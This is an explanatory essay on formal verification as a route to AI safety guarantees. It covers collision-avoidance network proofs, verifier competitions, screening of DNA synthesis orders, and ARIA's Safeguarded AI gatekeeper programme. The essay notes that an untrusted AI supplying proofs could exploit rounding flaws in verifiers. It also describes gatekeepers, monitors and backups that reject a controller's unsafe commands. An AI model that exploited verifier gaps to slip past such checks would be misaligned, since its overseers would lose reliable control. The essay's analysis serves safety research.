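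Bak and Tran worked backwards from every possible near mid-air collision. They divided these collisions into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, then ran the networks to check whether the networks would have advised the turn that led there. If so, they went back another second. If a path reached back to where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active, the system would fail to prevent that collision. To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded the networks' inputs, at first to the nearest 500 feet, 100 feet per second and about 1.5 degrees.

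The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. The aircraft also came too close when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks, so rounding was not to blame. In one case, a slow aircraft turned as soon as the intruder came into range but still couldn't get out of its way. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to a network.

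Bak and Tran did prove that the rounded system never allows a near mid-air collision in their model if the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Checking the 3.7 million cases took 32 minutes. The proof doesn't cover the original networks, but a manufacturer could install the rounded system instead. At speeds slightly below 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and the original networks failed too.

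Random simulation was much worse at finding these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, and found about 17 near mid-air collisions per batch. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of batches would contain none. In the simulated near collisions that began at different altitudes, the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a near collision in which it flew at 964. For aircraft at the same altitude, the corresponding speeds were 452 and 882.

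However, a failure rate also depends on how often each kind of encounter occurs, which simulation can take into account. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft meets another once in 100 flight hours. To stay within aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, at most one encounter in ten million could end in a collision. By the 3/T rule, 30 million simulated encounters without a collision would support that figure with 95% confidence, provided the simulated encounters resemble real traffic. Bak and Tran ran ten times as many. The networks would not have passed, because an earlier simulation that included errors in sensing and control put the chance of a near mid-air collision at about one in 10,000. That is a thousand times higher than the limit, although not every near mid-air collision is an actual collision.

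### What the flight model assumes

Bak and Tran chose assumptions that favour the system, reasoning that it should at least be safe under ideal conditions. Such assumptions make sense when looking for failures, since a system that fails under ideal conditions isn't safe. For a proof of safety, the assumptions have to hold in real flight, and engineers could check them in the following ways.

| Assumption | Possible check |
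|---|---|
| Sensors measure positions, headings and speeds exactly, and detect the intruder before it comes within ten nautical miles | Fly pairs of aircraft with accurate position recorders, compare the records with the sensor readings, and allow for the errors in the model |
| The aircraft obeys at once, turns at exactly the required rate and keeps a constant speed | Measure delays and turn rates in flight at different speeds, loads and winds, and test remote pilots in simulators |
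| The intruder flies straight at a constant speed | Compare the model with radar records of real encounters |
| Only one intruder is nearby | Count how often several aircraft come within range together |
| Collisions happen only at the moments, one second apart, when the networks run | Extend the calculation to the time in between |

Some of these assumptions can be shown to be false without new measurements. At 1,200 feet per second, an aircraft has to bank at about 63 degrees to make a level turn of 3 degrees per second, and no aircraft can roll that far instantly. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at that speed, cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran note that a more cautious calculation, starting from larger sets of positions, could cover the gaps between checks.

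The intruder is the hardest part to model. A useful proof has to limit what the intruder may do. A nondeterministic model that let it make any manoeuvre at any time would avoid assumptions about its pilot, but no collision avoidance system could pass, because a faster aircraft whose pilot wants a collision can always cause one. Radar records can show how pilots usually behave, but not how they will behave in the rarest encounters.

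Delays and sensor errors are easier to include. Bak and Tran describe an earlier closed-loop study that used a method that can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and slow pilots. The study examined Horizontal CAS, a similar but simpler system, and took 227 hours of processor time even with the speeds of the two aircraft fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second. Bak and Tran's own method took about a minute for the same two speeds, but that analysis assumed perfect sensors and instant turns. Other researchers have verified the full ACAS Xu networks in closed loop, but only for small sets of starting positions.

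### Proofs about numbers that computers don't use

Even a proof that covers only a network's outputs can be wrong because of rounding. Most verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round after every step. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, so then subtracting 100 million gives 0. Subtracting 100 million before adding the 1 gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which a particular chip adds numbers.

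Reluplex itself rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculates from the original equations if the error exceeds one in a million. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't guarantee a correct result.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that rounding errors can be exploited to make verifiers give wrong results. A verifier had declared a trained network robust, meaning that small changes to certain inputs would not change its answer, but Jia and Rinard efficiently found inputs for which this was false. They also designed networks that made another verifier give wrong results. This matters particularly for Tegmark and Omohundro's idea of accepting programs and proofs from an untrusted AI, because the AI might look for such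 gaps. Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier has to model the rounding exactly or allow for the largest error it could cause. Bak and Tran's method avoids the problem for the networks themselves, since it runs them instead of reasoning about their arithmetic.

### Where verification stands in 2026

Verifiers have improved greatly since Reluplex. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, which had eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks, including the five that Reluplex had failed to settle. The time limit was 116 seconds per task, or six hours in total. The best tools now run on graphics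 processors, but they still combine the two steps used on the toy network, calculating limits and splitting where the limits are too loose.

The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs, but size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The two best tools solved 20 of 21 tasks on image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters, though these networks have only five inputs. The best tool solved 38 of 60 much harder tasks on networks that classify small images.

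Frontier language models are transformers, and they are far larger than any network in the competition. One set of tasks is specifically about transformers, but its two image classifiers have at most 76,000 parameters each. Their designers kept them to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify, and the networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The image-generating tasks also include larger transformers, but these have only five inputs. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as the largest network in the competition and 2.3 million times as many as the larger of the two image classifiers. Some researchers have begun to work on GPT-type models, but the competition doesn't include any.

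The verifiers also make mistakes. Of the winning tool's more than 3,100 answers, one was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The fourth-place tool gave 94 such answers. These numbers may include false alarms, which are harmless, as well as false proofs. But even one false proof in 3,000 would be a far larger risk than a proven limit of one in a billion. The organisers hope eventually to require proof certificates, which would expose such mistakes. For now, they generally accept a tool's claim that a rule holds unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

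Rounding complicates even this. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted limits, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right. The 2026 rules require the input to be exactly within the limits and test it on one standard version of the network software. Ladner and colleagues admit that a borderline case could still give a different result on another version.

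Most of the rules in the competition concern outputs. Many require an image classifier to give the same answer when every pixel changes slightly. Others set limits on a prediction, or require it to rise when a certain input rises. A few are closer to outcomes because the network being checked includes a model of physical motion. In one set of 80 tasks, tools must determine whether a network can keep a simulated quadcopter stable, and two tools solved them all. But the simulation models the quadcopter's motion with a small neural network trained to approximate the equations of flight, so someone would have to check that approximation too.

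The competition's closest tasks to chatbots are 1,080 that involve classifying sentences, such as medical questions or questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes. The verifier checks only the small network. Researchers generated rewordings of each original sentence and drew the smallest box, in 30 dimensions, that contained them all. The network had to put every point in the box in the right class. This held for 418 boxes and failed for 662, even though the networks had been trained to resist such changes. A failure may not matter in practice, because the misclassified point might not correspond to any real sentence. A proof also doesn't cover every way of asking the question, because a rewording that the researchers didn't generate could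 lie outside the box.

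## A DNA synthesiser that provably refuses dangerous sequences

Biological harm is harder to define than a mid-air collision, and the laws that govern it are harder to write down than the well-understood laws of flight. A DNA synthesiser is a machine that builds DNA from a customer's sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four chemical units of DNA. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop medicines and vaccines, but someone could also try to order the genes of a dangerous virus.

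Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a scenario published by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, in which a terrorist group uses advanced AI to design such a virus and hires a laboratory to make its DNA. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, proofs would stop the attack at several stages. AI design tools would produce only designs provably safe for humans, and synthesisers would not run without a proof of safety. Tegmark also lists a designer pandemic among the harms he wants the laws of physics to make impossible.

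This proposal is one of Dalrymple and colleagues' worked examples. An AI system uses a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease to check whether a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below "a conservatively specified bound". In the same paper, they describe a more modest machine that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", which they count among the easy early projects that need no complex specification or world model.

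### A list of sequences or a rule about harm

For the modest machine, experts write a list of dangerous sequences, and the specification is:

for every sequence s, if s matches an entry on the list, the machine does not make s.

There are about 10^60 possible sequences of 100 letters, so nobody can test them all. But the proof is no harder than many that researchers have completed for other software. The screening program moves along the order one position at a time and compares the sequence there with the list. An engineer proves that if the program has caught every match starting in the first k positions, then after one more step it has caught every match starting in the first k + 1. So the program catches every match in an order of any length. Because the proof holds whatever customers order, the world model has to describe only the machine, including the assumption that it builds exactly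 what the program approved.

For the ambitious machine, the specification is:

for every sequence s that the machine makes, the probability that s causes serious harm is at most p.

To prove this, the engineer has to know what s could do after it leaves the machine.

| Part of the proof | Fixed list | Any sequence that could cause serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The machine | The machine, human biology, and how people might use or spread the product |
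| Cases to cover | Every possible order | Every possible order, every use of the product and every person exposed to it |
| Where biologists' judgement enters | Before the proof, when they write the list | Inside the proof, as part of the world model |

Biology experts still have to decide which sequences belong on the list, and the proof doesn't check their decisions. Suppose one dangerous order in 100 is for a sequence that the experts left out. A machine with a flawless proof will still make it. Even if the proof puts the chance of making a listed sequence below one in a billion, the machine can't reduce the number of dangerous sequences made by more than a factor of 100.

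Dalrymple and colleagues also want the machine to accept sequences that could benefit people. Without that requirement, a machine that refused every order would satisfy both specifications. Similarly, a program that always returned an empty list satisfied GPT-4's faulty specification for finding common elements.

A well-chosen list causes scientists little disruption. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) reports a trial of list-based screening on real orders. Over 99% of the sequences passed, and 96% matched nothing. Every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched, so none of the refusals was a random false alarm. The system also passed every order for DNA used to store digital data. The researchers estimate that it would initially refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. Approved scientists could attach a digital permit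 to their orders to obtain the listed hazards they are allowed to work with. But these numbers are about harmless orders and don't measure how many dangerous sequences the list leaves out.

### What a model of the body would need

Dickson criticised the ambitious machine in 2024. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for deriving what a new virus would do to a person. In his view, the only precise way to find out would be to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years.

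Nobody can do anything close to this. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a "minimal cell", which has two billion atoms and is much simpler than a human cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating all of them for a year in the same detail would take about 10^18 times as much computation, even if human cells were equally simple and never affected one another.

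To run a simulation, scientists would also have to measure the body's current state, or initial conditions, which Dickson says is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain. The map took up 1,400 terabytes, so a whole brain at that resolution would take up about 1.4 billion terabytes. People still had to correct the mapping software's mistakes by hand.

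Dickson also argues that if such proofs were practical, he would expect some to exist already, because a proof that a drone can't crash or that a synthesiser can't make smallpox would be worth a lot of money. The closest example he finds is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. But by one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson concludes that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats are unlikely in the near term. He doesn't expect AI at the level of a human expert to change this quickly, because human experts have already spent decades on these models.

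His case is strong against any proof that has to predict exactly what happens in the body. However, many proofs don't need an exact prediction. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring. If there is no friction, the total energy E never changes, and stretching or squeezing the spring by a distance x takes up ½kx² of it, where k is the spring's stiffness. The weight can therefore never move further from its resting point than

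√(2E/k).

A spring with one joule of energy and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre can never stretch more than ten centimetres, and we can prove this without simulating its motion. So the difficulty of simulating a body doesn't by itself rule out a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. But the proof would need something that limits what a sequence can do in a body, as energy limits the spring, and biologists know of nothing so general.

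Dickson's argument is weak against a synthesiser that only checks orders against a list of dangerous sequences, as one of his readers objected. A program can make that comparison without a model of the body.

### What known physics leaves out

Omohundro replied that people do have a complete formal understanding of the physical laws that govern everyday life. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and Einstein's theory of gravity together account for everything in ordinary experience. Carroll's claim covers energies up to 100 billion electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves fewer than ten electronvolts. Engineers work with simpler models of fluids, beams and circuits, and Omohundro wants to translate these into a language such as Lean so that computers can check proofs about them. He added that nobody has to verify every possible system,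 because engineers can design new ones to be easy to verify.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that people can know the laws without being able to work out their consequences. Engineers choose different approximations for different problems and use measurements to find out which ones work. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict in detail how it freezes. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models derived from physics just below the top of their ladder, but they acknowledge a similar problem. They expect such models to require an immense amount of computation, and suggest building them up from simpler approximations.

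Engineers can design the synthesiser to be easier to verify, but they have no such control over the human body.

Dalrymple and colleagues admit in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough for safety. They give the example of whether a molecule is toxic to humans, which depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. The laws of physics determine how a body changes from one moment to the next, but not what kind of body it is. Chocolate that is harmless to a person can poison a dog, although the same laws apply to both.

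The harm a virus does also depends on people's immunity from past infections and vaccines, and on how many others each infected person meets, both of which change over time. A virus that would barely spread now might spread widely a generation after vaccination against it stops, so a proof that was sound when the machine made the sequence could later be out of date.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to infer the missing facts from data and to allow cautiously for what remains uncertain. This is reasonable, but the guarantee is only as good as the data. The appeal to known physics removes the worry that some undiscovered force might upset the proof, but that was never the main reason to doubt a biological model.

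Omohundro accepts that AI can't yet tell whether an arbitrary sequence is harmful. He thinks designers should therefore be extremely conservative. For example, a synthesiser might make only sequences that a governing body has declared safe and signed with a cryptographic key.

### Refusing whenever in doubt

A conservative machine would refuse every sequence that it couldn't show to be safe using its world model. The number of harmless sequences it refused would depend on how loose the model's limits were, and limits can become loose quickly. Omohundro illustrates this with the expression x − x, which is always 0. Suppose a program is given only that x is between 0 and 1, and treats the two x's as if they could differ. It calculates that the answer is between −1 and 1. Splitting the range into ten parts and treating each part separately narrows this to between −0.1 and 0.1. But with 30 uncertain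 quantities, ten parts for each would make 10^30 cases.

A cell contains thousands of quantities that affect one another. A model that treated them as independent would allow combinations that never occur in a living cell, and would probably find a possible route to harm for almost every sequence. Omohundro notes that more sophisticated provers can track how quantities are related. They can do this only if somebody has put the relationships into the model, and for the human body many of them are unknown.

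His signed list of approved sequences is the most cautious option, because the machine refuses everything else, including new hazards. The proof is about as simple as the one for a list of forbidden sequences. But scientists often need sequences that nobody has made before, and someone has to review each one. If they submitted 10,000 new sequences a day and each review took an hour, the governing body would need 1,250 reviewers working eight-hour days. A proof about the machine would not reduce the chance that those reviewers approve something dangerous.

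Hatfield-Dodds challenged supporters of guaranteed safe AI to write a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, who works on making DNA synthesis secure. People who study how to protect against a hazard often have to work with something close to it, so a cautious rule could stop their research too.

Statistics offers another way to limit missed hazards. Hasan (2026), in *CRC-Screen*, used a method called conformal risk control. In its simplest form, a program gives each sequence a danger score, and the developer sets aside n known hazards for calibration. The program then flags anything that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring of these. If the next hazard comes from the same source as the other n, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to have the lowest score. The chance that the next one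 scores below all the others, so that the program misses it, is therefore at most

1/(n + 1).

The lowest miss rate Hasan could certify was 1.77%, which corresponds to about 55 calibration hazards. To certify a miss rate of one in 1,000, a developer would need 999 hazards, and the public protein database Hasan used has enough. Certifying one in a billion would take almost a billion known hazards, and nobody has that many.

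This limit applies only to hazardous orders. If one order in a million were hazardous, a machine that missed 1.77% of them would make a hazardous sequence about once in 56 million orders. But nobody has a reliable figure for how often people place hazardous orders, and a single determined group could change that frequency.

Hasan's results also show that certifying a limit on missed toxins can lead to many false alarms. When a toxin came from a biological family missing from the list, its search score was no higher than those of harmless sequences. To stay within the certified miss rate, the program had to set its threshold so low that it flagged every harmless sequence in the test. Hasan then combined two measures of similarity to known toxins with the ratings of five language models. With a permitted miss rate of 5%, the combined program missed no toxins in ten tests, each on a different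 left-out family, and raised no false alarms in nine of them.

That is a large improvement for unfamiliar families. But the certificate depends on future hazards resembling the calibration set, and a new kind of hazard, or one chosen to cause harm, may not. A developer can therefore justify a limit on misses among hazards like those already known. Neither statistics nor an incomplete biological model can justify a limit for other hazards, unless the machine refuses almost everything new.

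### Hardware that enforces the rule

A screening rule protects people only if the machine can't run without applying it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "provably compliant hardware", devices that act only after a secure chip has checked that the action obeys a formal rule. To enforce Omohundro's list of approved sequences, the governing body would sign each sequence with a secret key, and the chip in the synthesiser would let the machine start only if the signature was valid. Sensors would monitor conditions such as temperature, pressure, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. If they detected tampering, the chip would erase its cryptographic keys, and the machine would stop working. Apple's products already contain a related device, the Secure Enclave, which stores keys separately from the rest of the system, though without a proof that nobody can break into it.

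The chip's program is small, and the verification of the seL4 kernel suggests that engineers could prove it correct. They would have much more trouble with the physical device. Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack, which they list as an unsolved problem. The proof would require a complete description of what an attacker could do. The researchers who verified the Wi-Fi handshake lacked one, and so did those who wrote proofs about processors before anyone knew of Spectre. The sensors also have to be trustworthy. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest using several and comparing their readings, but they say that nobody has yet developed a formal way to measure sensor reliability.

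A proof about the chip's design also doesn't show that the factory followed that design. Tegmark and Omohundro want engineers to develop hardware that inspectors can examine for hidden flaws. Dickson doubts this would be practical, because a buyer would have to establish that every relevant part of the machine matched the proof. He expects any such guarantee to require intensive and continuous physical inspections.

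The signatures also depend on an assumption, which is that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any attacker to solve. Cryptographers believe this but have not proved it. Omohundro acknowledges that cryptographers add such beliefs to their proofs as axioms, and that quantum computers would make some of the beliefs false. Tegmark and Omohundro also point out that erasing keys has a practical drawback, because an attacker could disable a machine just by setting off its sensors.

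Engineers could still support a claim that accidental failure is very improbable by fitting two independent chips, like the lift's two switches. But an attacker may find one weakness that defeats both chips. Nobody can measure how often even the modest machine would fail under deliberate attack, and confidence in it depends on the assumptions about the hardware.

Nobody seems to have demonstrated this kind of guarantee for a much simpler physical device. In 2024, Hatfield-Dodds offered to stake up to $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would design and build a provably unpickable lock by the end of 2026. One of Dalrymple's co-authors took the bet. They agreed that supporters would have to make at least three identical locks, and arranged for a third party to settle disputes. Another commenter had warned that any definition of "picking" would have gaps that nobody anticipated. The co-author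 later put the chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. That estimate reflects a lack of attempts, so it is only weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible.

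## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024, the UK state research agency ARIA gave £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, directed by David Dalrymple. At the launch, TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported that ARIA planned to demonstrate such guarantees in one area, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA has since cancelled the parts of the programme that would have tested the idea most directly, so it matters whether the agency did this because of something it had learned about proofs.

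### How a gatekeeper would work

In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) set out the original plan. Testers can try only a finite number of situations, but he wanted an upper bound on the probability of harm that holds for every plausible starting condition. He proposed a gatekeeper, a system that lets an AI agent act only where a proof certificate shows that the action stays within agreed limits. People would build a gatekeeper for each application, with help from the frontier models it is meant to make safe.

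AI models would first help experts build the world model, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, for example by extracting equations from scientific papers and measurements from spreadsheets. The experts would then write the safety specification in the same terms. Teams of people would audit both, because every later proof would assume they were correct. The programme therefore needed a language that both people and proof checkers could read. Dalrymple also wanted models from different fields to fit together so that, for example, a lockdown in an epidemic model would change electricity demand in a grid model.

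Next, AI models would search for a proof that the system meets the specification. A small, formally verified checker would accept or reject each proof they found, so nobody would have to trust the models. A typical proof would show that if the system starts in a certain condition, the probability of harm by a certain time is at most p.

A supermartingale, one kind of certificate on Dalrymple's list, shows how a proof can limit a probability. It gives every state of the world model a danger score that is never negative, is at least 1 in every harmful state, and on average never rises from one step to the next. The chance of ever reaching a harmful state is then no greater than the starting score. By the same reasoning, a gambler who starts with £1, plays a fair game and can't borrow has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever holding £1,000. If the guarantee covers only a limited period, the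 score can also depend on the time left. Finding a suitable score may be very hard, but a checker only has to confirm that these conditions hold for a single step from each state, without following long sequences of events.

Frontier models are far too large for today's verifiers, so developers would turn one into a controller that is easier to verify, for instance by shrinking it. Whenever the verifier found a situation where the controller broke the specification, developers would add that situation to the training.

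The finished controller would be deployed with a backup, which would take over if the gatekeeper couldn't verify the main controller's next action. The backup would be less efficient, but its guarantees would be stronger and hold in more situations. As in the insulin pump example, a monitor would also compare incoming data with the world model. Each guarantee would cover a limited period, so the gatekeeper would have to keep renewing it.

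The first version of the plan, from February 2024, accepted only sound bounds. Dalrymple's revised version also accepts estimates that are correct only asymptotically, if developers combine them with a search for the worst case. The certificate for such an estimate can be a record of a randomised calculation. A checker can confirm that the random numbers came from a trustworthy public source and that the calculation followed its rules. But it can't confirm that the calculation ran for long enough, so the estimate may be far from the true probability, as in the random walk example. Accepting such estimates sets a lower standard than Dalrymple's comparison with nuclear power and passenger aviation suggests.

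### Balancing a power grid

An electricity grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. When supply falls short, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 hertz (in Britain). If it drops too far, people lose power. One of Dalrymple's possible demonstrations was real-time dispatch, which means deciding from moment to moment how much power each source should supply. He gives no figures for it, but an imaginary grid with large batteries and a neural network controller can show what a guarantee would involve.

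The state of this grid consists of its frequency, the output of each power station, the charge in the batteries and the demand. The model lets demand vary nondeterministically within a fixed range around its forecast, and this variation can lower the frequency by at most 0.1 hertz. Power stations of one gigawatt each also fail without warning, on average at most once in 100 hours across the whole grid. After a failure, the frequency falls by up to 0.25 hertz per second for 0.4 seconds, until the batteries make up the lost power, so each failure lowers it by at most another 0.1 hertz. Replacement power arrives within ten minutes and frees the batteries.

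The specification requires the frequency to stay above 49.5 hertz for the next hour, except with probability at most p. If three stations fail at once while demand is at its worst, the frequency falls by at most 0.4 hertz, to 49.6. To cover three failures for ten minutes, the batteries need three gigawatts of spare power and 500 megawatt-hours of charge. The grid therefore meets the specification if the controller never uses this reserve for anything else and no fourth station fails before replacement power arrives.

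The gatekeeper can enforce the reserve rule by calculating, before each command takes effect, whether the batteries would still hold enough charge afterwards. A controller that had learned to make money by selling stored electricity at busy times might propose a command that would leave too little. The gatekeeper would reject the command and hand control to a backup controller that keeps the batteries full.

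Whether too many stations fail together is a matter of chance. Suppose that failures are independent and occur at an average rate of λ per hour, that replacement power takes τ hours to arrive, and that the batteries can cover N failures at once. The probability that the batteries run short during an hour that starts with a full reserve is then at most

λ × (λτ)^N / N!

where N! means 1 × 2 × … × N. Here λ is 0.01 and τ is one sixth.

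| Failures the batteries can cover at once | Upper limit on the chance of low frequency in one hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 72 million |
| 3 | 1 in 130 billion |

With the largest reserve, the proven limit is 130 times stricter than aviation's limit of one in a billion hours. To support this limit by simulation alone, engineers would need about 390 billion simulated hours without a failure, so a proof has a clear advantage here.

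But the limit depends on the failures being independent. A lightning strike or a faulty software update might disconnect four stations at once. If this happened once in 50 years, the chance in any hour would be about one in 440,000, some 300,000 times the limit in the last row. An engineer would have to include such events in the world model to prove a correct limit, which would be much weaker than the incorrect one in 130 billion proved without them. Records can't show that such events are rare enough to ignore, because even 50 years without one would only show, with 95% confidence, that they happen less than once in about 17 years. The grid also changes, and Dalrymple lists keeping network models up to date, for instance with new rooftop solar panels, as a separate task that AI might help with.

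The specification has gaps too, since an overloaded power line can cut off a town while the frequency stays normal. Dalrymple suggests a specification closer to what people care about, which would limit the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. This sensibly excludes damage from a storm that no controller could have prevented. For a grid, however, someone has to decide what "nothing" means. If it means having no controller at all, the grid would soon fail, so even a poor controller would do well in the comparison. A regulator would presumably want to compare the AI with the existing operators instead.

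Dalrymple chose his possible demonstrations partly because they avoid some of these difficulties. He wanted areas where scientists largely agree on how things work and can measure them, where small initial differences don't lead to completely different outcomes, and where the main difficulty is the number of components. A power grid fits this description much better than the effect of a new virus on a human body, so a successful demonstration on a grid would not have shown that anyone could write a world model for the virus.

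### Three sceptical claims

The programme set out to refute three claims that Dalrymple expected sceptics to make, each with its own practical result.

| Sceptical claim | Planned answer |
|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world | A tool that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications for their own fields |
| Even with a specification, an AI system that provably meets it could not compete economically | A simulated controller with verified safety limits that performs better, and copes better with adverse events, than uncertified ones |
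| Even if such systems existed, people would use ordinary AI instead | An organisation that keeps one in everyday use |

These results would have shown a good deal about whether the method is practical, but less about how often the world model is wrong. A simulated controller operates inside the model, so its success can't reveal what the model leaves out. Everyday use can reveal this, but only slowly. By the 3/T rule, a year on one grid without a failure would give an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 2,900 hours. The claim of extreme improbability would still rest on the proof and on the evidence for its assumptions.

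Dalrymple's larger aim was for a successful programme to persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He used a simplified game-theoretic model to work out when rivals might rationally agree to this. In his summary, the approach would have to make superhuman AI safe to use within 15 years and, until then, provide more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. If the wait were too long or the benefits too small, each rival would do better to go ahead without guarantees.

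### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of the programme first. It had planned to give one organisation an £18 million grant to develop the AI for the whole workflow, with applications due by 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple explained that the agency had stopped the selection because every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the grant was meant to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that he and his colleagues would probably not choose any of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools for writing models and checking proofs.

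In the first half of 2026, ARIA also dropped the second phase of its work on cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment such as a power grid. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original aim was to offer a safer way of using AI than general access through a chatbot. This made most sense if developers kept the most dangerous models away from the public, because a gatekeeper protects people only from the AI system behind it, not from a similar system that someone else runs without one. ARIA had hoped developers would do this, but now considers that hope disproved.

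Around the same time, Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, replaced him as director. ARIA says the move was his decision and doesn't link it to any technical result.

*Safeguarded AI*, published by Ammann in May 2026, sets out a new plan for the programme. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will work on making society more resilient instead, beginning with verified software and cybersecurity. Proofs will first be used to protect other software from attackers, including those who use AI, whereas the original plan was to use them mainly to limit what a powerful AI system could do.

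These reasons concern how fast AI is improving, who can get hold of it and what governments are likely to agree on, rather than any finding about world models or specifications. ARIA has not said that a team tried to model a grid and failed, or that a controller with a valid proof did harm. It called off the demonstration before anyone carried it out, so the changes neither support nor refute the claim that proof can show failure to be extremely improbable. They also provide no evidence about whether another method could show this.

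The changes suggest that the approach is slow. Dalrymple said that AI was leaving less time to make a difference, and that results come much faster in information technology than elsewhere. When they had to choose, the programme's leaders focused on systems whose surroundings are easiest to describe.

Two passages in Ammann's plan come closer to a technical judgement. In one, she writes that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. She proposes training neural networks to produce certificates such as Lyapunov functions, which work much like the danger scores of a supermartingale. A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from rest and falls as the system settles, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Dalrymple's plan already included learned certificates, so this is at most a small retreat from it. The difficulty she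 describes is in finding the proof, and a better search would not make the model of the grid more accurate.

The other passage concerns scientific models of the climate, epidemics and the economy, where researchers often disagree about what causes what. Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check such models for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model can still be badly wrong, as the Castle Bravo designers found. If verifiers can establish only consistency, no proof based on the model can show how likely a disaster is in the real world.

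Ammann is still interested in physical systems. She hopes to certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup as a single unit, and energy remains on her list of fields. But cybersecurity is the first priority, and the programme ends in late 2027.

### What the funded teams have produced

ARIA let the first-phase teams on cyber-physical applications finish their work. Dalrymple had asked them to find out what users needed and to draft models by hand before the proof tools were ready, so their work is unlikely to produce a certified controller.

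One team at the University of Oxford worked on coordinating the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that will connect to Britain's grid. Many small AI controllers could learn to do this together, but the team says grid companies won't adopt them without safety guarantees. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two main results from 2026: a method for coordinating large numbers of these devices while allowing for uncertainty and the limits of the network, and a controller that adjusts the power use of AI data centres in real time to help steady the grid's frequency. Both are relevant to a grid like the imaginary one above, but the team's summary gives no proven limit on the probability of failure for either.

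Another team, SAILS, studied how medicines reach patients. It interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses for AI. ARIA reports that the team is now working with companies to build and test systems. The interviews should help with the specification, because people in the industry know which delays and shortages do the most harm, but they are less useful for estimating how often a rare shortage occurs.

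The theoretical work is broader, with 22 projects on the mathematics of world models, specifications and certificates listed on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page in June 2026. ARIA asked the project teams to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages that the rest of the programme would use. These languages could make it easier to write down what people know about a grid or a supply chain, including what they are unsure of, but people would still have to supply that knowledge.

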